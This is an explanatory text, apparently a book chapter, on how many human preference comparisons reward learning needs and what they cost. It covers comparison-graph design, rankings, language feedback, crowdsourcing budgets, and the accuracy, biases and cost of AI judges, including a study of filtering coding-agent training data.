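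This method is fragile when people make mistakes. A wrong answer at the first step puts the new alternative in the wrong half of the list, and no later question can move it back. Suppose neighbours on the list differ by 1 in reward, so that under the Bradley–Terry model a judgement between two neighbours is wrong 27% of the time. Taking the majority answer of about 60 people on each question is then enough to be 95% sure that all 573 answers are right, which makes some 34,000 judgements. Fewer would do, because only near-ties need many judgements, and most questions compare alternatives far apart on the list.

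Structure in people's preferences reduces the number of comparisons needed. As Shah and colleagues describe it, Kevin Jamieson and Robert Nowak's 2011 work assumes that each alternative is a point in a space with few dimensions, and that people prefer whichever alternative is closer to a fixed ideal point. With n alternatives in d dimensions, about d log n well-chosen comparisons are then enough to find the order, instead of about n log n.

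Suppose a hundred runs of the coffee robot differ in only one dimension, walking speed, and a person prefers speeds close to their ideal. If they choose between 80 and 100 centimetres per second, the answer shows only whether their ideal is below or above the midpoint, 90. Each of the 4,950 pairs has one such midpoint, and the person's order of preference depends only on where their ideal lies among the midpoints, so there are at most 4,951 possible orders. The program can find the right one in 13 questions by always asking about the middle of the remaining midpoints, since 13 answers can distinguish up to 2¹³, or 8,192, orders.

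The program has to choose those 13 questions carefully. To know the exact order, it needs the answers for the two pairs whose midpoints are just below and just above the ideal. If it picks pairs at random, it takes about 3,300 questions on average to get both. An approximate order takes far fewer questions. After 100 random questions, only about 2% of the possible orders remain.

A reward model also relies on structure. It learns one general rule for all clips instead of a separate value for each, so the number of comparisons depends mainly on how complicated people's preferences are. The method of Shao and colleagues needs few comparisons because it only has to learn how a user weighs known objectives. With k objectives, the user picks a favourite policy in k − 1 comparisons, and the program then estimates the values of up to k − 1 other policies relative to it. If each estimate took ten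 comparisons, five objectives would take at most 4 + 4 · 10 = 44. More precise estimates take few extra comparisons, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Much of the computing needs no human, and the program can reuse it for users with the same favourite.

### Which pairs to compare

When a developer can collect comparisons for only some of the pairs, the choice of pairs matters. In what Shah and colleagues call the comparison graph, each alternative is a dot, and a line joins two dots if someone has compared them. If the graph splits into two separate parts, no number of answers about the chosen pairs can show how the alternatives in one part compare with those in the other.

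A connected graph can still give imprecise estimates. Suppose people compare the first alternative with the second, the second with the third, and so on to the hundredth. To estimate the gap between the first and the last, the program has to add up 99 estimated gaps, and their errors accumulate. If people instead compare every alternative with the same reference, the program needs at most two estimated gaps to compare any two alternatives.

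We can calculate how much this matters. If people reported noisy numerical differences, the squared errors of all the estimates would add up to

(σ²/n) · Σ 1/λᵢ,

where n is the number of judgements and σ the noise in each. The λᵢ are the non-zero eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian. This is a matrix with the share of judgements that involve each alternative on its diagonal, and minus the share for each pair elsewhere. A bottleneck in the graph makes an eigenvalue small and the error large. For a hundred alternatives and judgements spread evenly over the chosen pairs, the formula gives these results:

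| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Judgements needed for equal accuracy (all pairs = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4,950 | 1 |
| Each alternative with ten random others | 500 | about 1.1 |
| Each alternative with one reference | 99 | 2.0 |
| All pairs within two groups of 50, plus one pair between the groups | 2,451 | 14 |
| A ring | 100 | 17 |
| A chain | 99 | 34 |

Random pairs do almost as well as all pairs, with a tenth as many pairs to compare. The two groups do badly despite their 2,451 pairs, because our only evidence of how the groups compare is a single pair. This could happen if two teams each compared their own model's answers thoroughly and shared only one question.

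Shah and colleagues conjecture that the same formula, apart from constant factors, applies to comparisons, and they have proved part of this. With d alternatives and n comparisons, the total error scales as d²/n when the comparisons cover all pairs, match every alternative against a single reference, or form certain sparse, well-connected graphs called expanders. For chains, rings and two weakly linked groups, it scales at least as fast as d³/n. In their simulations, all pairs and a single reference gave the lowest errors, and the chain and the two linked groups gave the highest.

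The table doesn't show one weakness of using a single reference, because the formula assumes every answer is equally informative. If the reference is much worse than everything else, it loses nearly every time, and those results give little information about the size of each gap. Choosing partners at random avoids this risk.

A more basic problem with language-model datasets is that people compare only answers to the same prompt, so the graph of comparisons consists of thousands of small, separate pieces. Only the reward model's general rules connect them. For example, it might learn that factual errors are bad whatever the question.

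### Getting more from each answer

A person who ranks nine answers from best to worst produces 9 · 8 / 2 = 36 comparisons. To compare 36 separate pairs, they would have to read 72 answers. But the 36 comparisons from a ranking depend on one another. If the person misreads the best answer and puts it last, that one mistake makes eight comparisons wrong.

To see how much the ranking is worth, suppose the nine answers are about equally good and the person follows the Plackett–Luce model, in which a ranking is a series of choices. A choice among m answers provides 1 − 1/m units of Fisher information about their rewards, so an ordinary comparison provides one half. The whole ranking provides

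(1 − 1/9) + (1 − 1/8) + … + (1 − 1/2) ≈ 6.17 units,

as much as about 12 separate comparisons. The person reads 9 answers instead of 24, which is a considerable saving, though much smaller than the 36 pairs suggest. A program that treats the pairs as independent will also underestimate its error by a factor of about 1.7. And if some pairs from a ranking end up in the training data and others in the test data, the test will be too easy.

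The useful length of a ranking is limited. Shah and colleagues prove that asking for the best of m alternatives, for a fixed m, reduces the error only by a constant factor. They also cite advice to show people no more than seven options, because people can keep only a few in mind.

A program can also build the ranking from ordinary comparisons. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called SeqRank, which shows the person one new clip at a time next to an earlier one. In the better of its two versions, the earlier clip is the best so far. Suppose four clips arrive with returns of 2, 5, 1 and 8, in that order. The second clip beats the first, the third loses to the second, and the fourth beats the second. The program infers that the fourth also beats the first and the third, so three answers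 give five ranked pairs.

For N answers, the average number of pairs is

2 · (N + 1 − Σ 1/n),

with the sum running from n = 1 to N + 1. A hundred answers give 192 pairs, or nearly two each. The other version, which compares each new clip with the one just before it, gives about 139, or 1.39 per answer. Both versions use 101 clips instead of 200, so people who remember the earlier clip have about half as much to watch.

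However, the inferred pairs contain no new information about what the person wants, because the program computes them from answers it already has. They add only the assumption that preferences never form cycles, which the Bradley–Terry model makes anyway. A wrong answer about the best clip so far can spread to every pair that the program infers from it. Still, with the better version of the method, simulated walking robots earned 29.0% more reward than with ordinary pairs, and simulated robot arms succeeded 25.0% more often. Some of this gain may come from comparing every new clip with a good one rather than from the inferred pairs.

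In their household-robot study, Hwang and colleagues report that comparing groups of trajectories instead of single ones raised the win rate from 55.2% to 65.0%, a relative gain of 17.8%. The method halved the number of answers but not the viewing time. Ten comparisons between groups of five, with just as many trajectories to watch, led to a win rate of 58.8%. The method that took the least human effort did surprisingly well. ChatGPT translated a single written instruction into weights for the robot's objectives, and the win rate reached 60.0% without anyone watching a trajectory.

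A typed remark can give more information than a choice between two clips. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people watched a robot arm reach for a spoon hanging above a pan and, after each trajectory, typed a remark such as "move farther from the stove". If a person can ask for more or less of one of three qualities (here speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon), the remark can distinguish six cases and provide up to 2.6 bits, while a choice between two clips provides at most one.

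To use these remarks, the program first has to learn what they mean. It turns each trajectory into a list of numbers φ and each remark into a list ψ. For training examples in which remark l describes how trajectory B differs from trajectory A, it minimises

− log σ( ψ_l · (φ_B − φ_A) ).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a new purpose, which is to make the numbers for "faster" point from slower trajectories towards faster ones. When a user later says "faster", the program can use that direction to change the reward.

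Ten people taught the robot with 20 remarks and with 20 comparisons; five started with remarks and five with comparisons. A remark took 11.3% less time than a comparison on average, including typing, because people watched only one trajectory. They also rated the robot's best trajectory higher over the course of training when they used remarks, and the survey scores for remarks were 23.9% higher. Nine people found remarks time-efficient, while only one said the same of comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient, and only six found remarks convenient. Remarks also require a lot of preparation before the first user can start. The robot needed 321 recorded trajectories and 496 sentences to learn from, and researchers had to define the three qualities by hand.

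Finally, the program can choose better questions, though the measured savings are much smaller than the walking-speed example suggests. In another study with ten people, Hirota and colleagues chose the trajectories to show by mutual information, which measures how much information the answer is expected to provide. Survey scores were 8.31% higher than with random trajectories, and the difference in how people rated the robot's best trajectory could easily be due to chance. The robot had only 32 trajectories and showed 20 in each session, so the two methods inevitably showed many of the same ones. A larger collection would leave more room for good choices.

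### The bill so far

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for most of their simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each Atari game. People took three to five seconds on average to answer, and the experiments required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Teaching the backflips took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model scored the rest.

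These low figures depend on very short clips. A pair of clips lasting one to two seconds each can't take much less than three seconds to judge. In early tests, even shorter clips saved hardly any time per answer. Longer clips were more useful per answer but less useful per second of video.

Developers who plan with simulated evaluators can underestimate how many human comparisons they need. On the Atari games, a set of human comparisons often worked only as well as a simulated set 40% smaller. At that ratio, a developer whose simulation took 3,300 comparisons would need about 5,500 from people. On the robot tasks, human comparisons were between half as efficient and equally as efficient as simulated ones, except in one case where they did better.

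Language-model datasets are larger, and each judgement takes longer. Three to five people judged each of the 6,766 training pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference from 2024, making between 20,000 and 34,000 judgements in total. In 2025, Whitfill and Slocum's five labellers judged more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers, or about 5,000 each. If each pair took two minutes, this would be over 830 hours in total, or about a month of full-time work for each labeller. Their labels also included payments, which took slightly longer than plain choices. The 1.8 million Arena votes that Bakshi and colleagues analysed in 2026 came from visitors to a website, but a developer can't choose what those visitors ask about.

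The total cost follows from a few quantities:

cost = pairs · judgements per pair · time per judgement · wage / share of answers kept.

The time includes watching or reading both alternatives. The last term covers quality control, because developers usually pay for answers they later discard. If they keep four answers in five, each usable answer costs 25% more.

The formula covers one round of labelling, but people often have to be available at the right times to keep answering while the policy trains. Christiano and colleagues attribute the irregular progress of their one-legged robot to a contractor who didn't follow the usual labelling schedule. A team that buys one large dataset at the start avoids this scheduling problem, but risks behaviour like the overlong rallies in Pong.

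### A budget for a hundred images

Saraee, Jalal and Betke (2018) published enough figures in *SAVOIAS* to work out a real budget. To measure how complex people find 1,420 images, from advertisements to abstract paintings, they asked crowdworkers to choose the more complex image in each pair and paid them $0.10 per page of ten pairs. Five people judged each pair.

For a hundred paintings in the Suprematist style, they used all 4,950 pairs:

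4,950 · 5 · $0.01 = $247.50.

For a hundred photographs of interiors, 2,000 randomly chosen pairs cost $100. Across all seven categories, about 37,650 pairs and 188,000 judgements cost roughly $1,900. These sums leave out the platform's fees and the researchers' time.

Comparing every pair of paintings cost $147.50 more than comparing 2,000 pairs. If the answers are independent and the pairs are near-ties under the Bradley–Terry model, the extra comparisons reduced the typical error in an image's score from about 0.14 to about 0.09. Most pairs are less evenly matched, so the real errors are larger, but the ratio is still a fair guide. Spending two and a half times as much reduces the error by a little over a third.

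To guard against careless work, Saraee and colleagues admitted only contributors with a good record, limited each to 300 tasks, and mixed in test questions with known answers. They paid everybody but kept only the answers of people who got at least 90% of the test questions right.

The price of one cent per judgement dates from 2018 and was for a quick look at two pictures. It works out to $9 an hour if each pair takes four seconds, or $3.60 if each takes ten. If a doctor costs $60 an hour and takes five minutes to compare two pieces of medical advice, each judgement costs $5. The same design, with every pair judged five times, would then cost $123,750.

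At that price the choice of pairs becomes important. If the developer compares each alternative with ten random others and asks three doctors about each pair, 1,500 judgements cost $7,500. The typical error rises from 0.09 to about 0.38. This is usually good enough to order two alternatives that differ by 1 in reward, but it says little about those that differ by 0.1. (The wage and the time are invented. The rest of the calculation uses the same assumptions as for the images.)

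### Labels from AI models

An AI model can judge a pair for less than a cent, even if the material is long. *MetaCurate* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, October 2026) used the language model GPT-5.6 Luna to compare the work of coding agents, which are AI programs that repair software by reading files, running commands and editing code. A call to Luna cost about $0.004, compared with $0.14 for the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. The records of an agent's work can be as long as a book, so people could hardly compare thousands of them.

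How well AI judges' labels match people's depends on the task. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons between chatbot answers, about as often as people agreed with one another. It also described AI judges' biases towards answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own answers. In other settings, Bansal and colleagues and Whitfill and Slocum found that people agreed with one another only 63% to 67% of the time, and an AI judge can't agree with everyone when people disagree.

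Position is the easiest bias to check for. Kim and colleagues showed Luna 6,673 pairs in both orders. It picked the same winner both times in 5,674 cases, or 85%, and they discarded the rest. The verdict changed more often for pairs close in rank. The 13,346 calls cost about $53, so each comparison they kept cost about a cent.

Comparisons that pass this check may still be unreliable. A judge that chooses at random both times will agree with itself half the time. So if the judge chose at random on all 999 discarded pairs, about 999 more would have passed by chance, or roughly one in six of the pairs that remain.

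In a test with 100 pairs, four AI judges from three companies agreed with one another 90% to 96% of the time. These figures count only pairs on which each judge's verdict stayed the same when the order was swapped, so they leave out many of the hardest cases. They also don't measure agreement with people, and models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes.

Shared or systematic mistakes matter more than random ones, because additional labels don't remove them. For the estimated gap between two alternatives,

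average squared error = bias² + v/n,

where n is the number of comparisons and v, for near-ties under Bradley–Terry, is 4. Suppose an AI judge likes long answers and adds 0.3 to their reward, so that a long answer beats an equally good short one 57% of the time. With unlimited free comparisons, the typical error is still 0.3. Unbiased people reach the same accuracy with 4/0.3², or about 44, comparisons, and from then on they do better than any number of AI labels.

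A mixed system can use people where they are most useful, for example by sending them only the pairs on which the AI judge changes its verdict. In Kim and colleagues' data, that would be 999 pairs. With three people per pair, it would take about 3,000 human judgements instead of 20,000 for the whole set.

But a judge that always prefers the longer answer gives the same verdict in both orders, so this rule would never send that judge's typical mistakes to a person. The developer also has to check a random sample of the confident verdicts. If people disagree with 10% of 300 such verdicts, the true disagreement rate is probably between about 7% and 13%. If the disagreements follow a pattern, such as nearly all involving length, the developer can correct for it or return that kind of pair to people.

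### When comparing everything costs too much

Kim and colleagues wanted to pick the 1,000 most useful training examples from 4,286 attempts at repairing software. Test results were of limited help, because on 90% of the problems the attempts either all passed or all failed. Test results also don't show whether a successful attempt contains pointless detours or a failed one contains a good diagnosis. In 28.3% of the pairs they checked where one attempt had succeeded and the other had failed, an AI judge considered the failed one more useful for training.

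Comparing all the attempts with each other would have meant judging 9.2 million pairs. At $0.004 per call, with each pair judged in both orders, this would have cost about $73,000. The study also used a second collection of 17,220 attempts, published by the chip company Nvidia. Comparing all 148 million pairs in that collection would have cost about $1.2 million.

A language model therefore scores each attempt on its own, using up to nine criteria and a separate call for each. At the same price per call, scoring costs at most $154 for the first collection and $620 for the second. Doubling the number of attempts doubles this cost, whereas it roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

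Sorting takes fewer comparisons than judging every pair, so it is a fairer alternative to weigh against scoring. With a perfectly consistent judge, and each pair judged in both orders, sorting the first collection would take about 45,500 comparisons and cost $364, and the second about 217,500 and $1,740. These sums aren't prohibitive, but this judge contradicts itself on 15% of pairs, which would raise the cost. Placing each new attempt would also take another dozen or so comparisons, whereas a single score is available immediately and doesn't depend on the rest of the collection.

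Single scores have their own weaknesses. Kim and colleagues found that two criteria in a sensible-looking, hand-written set of six gave almost every attempt the same score. Five plausible formulas for combining the same scores also produced quite different sets of 50 attempts, with any two sets sharing an average of 20 to 41 attempts.

MetaCurate uses comparisons to correct these weaknesses. It starts with a filter, a small program that combines fixed rules, criteria for the language model and a formula for the final score. The search then repeats these steps:

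- Sol Pro reads examples of pairs that the filter orders differently from the AI judge, with the judge's reasons, and proposes up to three revised filters.
- Luna scores sample attempts with each revision.
- The program measures how often each filter agrees with the judge on a fixed set of comparisons that Sol Pro never sees.
- A revision replaces the current filter only if it agrees clearly more often, and does so again when Luna repeats the scoring.

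The measure of agreement, called concordance, is

C = (pairs in the judge's order + ½ · ties) / all judged pairs.

The search started from one generic criterion and reached a concordance of 0.912 on the fixed comparisons and 0.896 on attempts it had not used. It tested 45 filters and cost roughly $190. A rival method, which trains a model to test each revision, tested only 3 filters and cost about $659.

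The researchers then trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a fairly small language model, on different selections. The table shows the share of 500 software problems it solved in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified:

| Training examples | First collection | Nvidia's collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| 1,000 at random | 61.7% | 52.9% |
| 1,000 by hand-written rules | 63.1% | 54.4% |
| 1,000 by MetaCurate | 64.0% | 56.5% |
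| The whole collection | 63.1% | 54.0% |

MetaCurate came first on both collections, but its lead over the hand-written rules on the first is less than a point and could easily be chance. Its leads over random selection, 2.3 and 3.6 points, are more convincing. Each percentage is the average of three tests of a single trained model, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

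The filter learned to imitate an AI judge, and no person checked whether that judge's preferences were sound. If Luna overvalues tidy-looking work, a filter with higher concordance will overvalue it too. The software problems allow an independent check, because a program can test the repairs. Essays and advice have no such test, so a developer who replaces comparisons with single scores would need some human comparisons to check whether the scores still reflect what people prefer.
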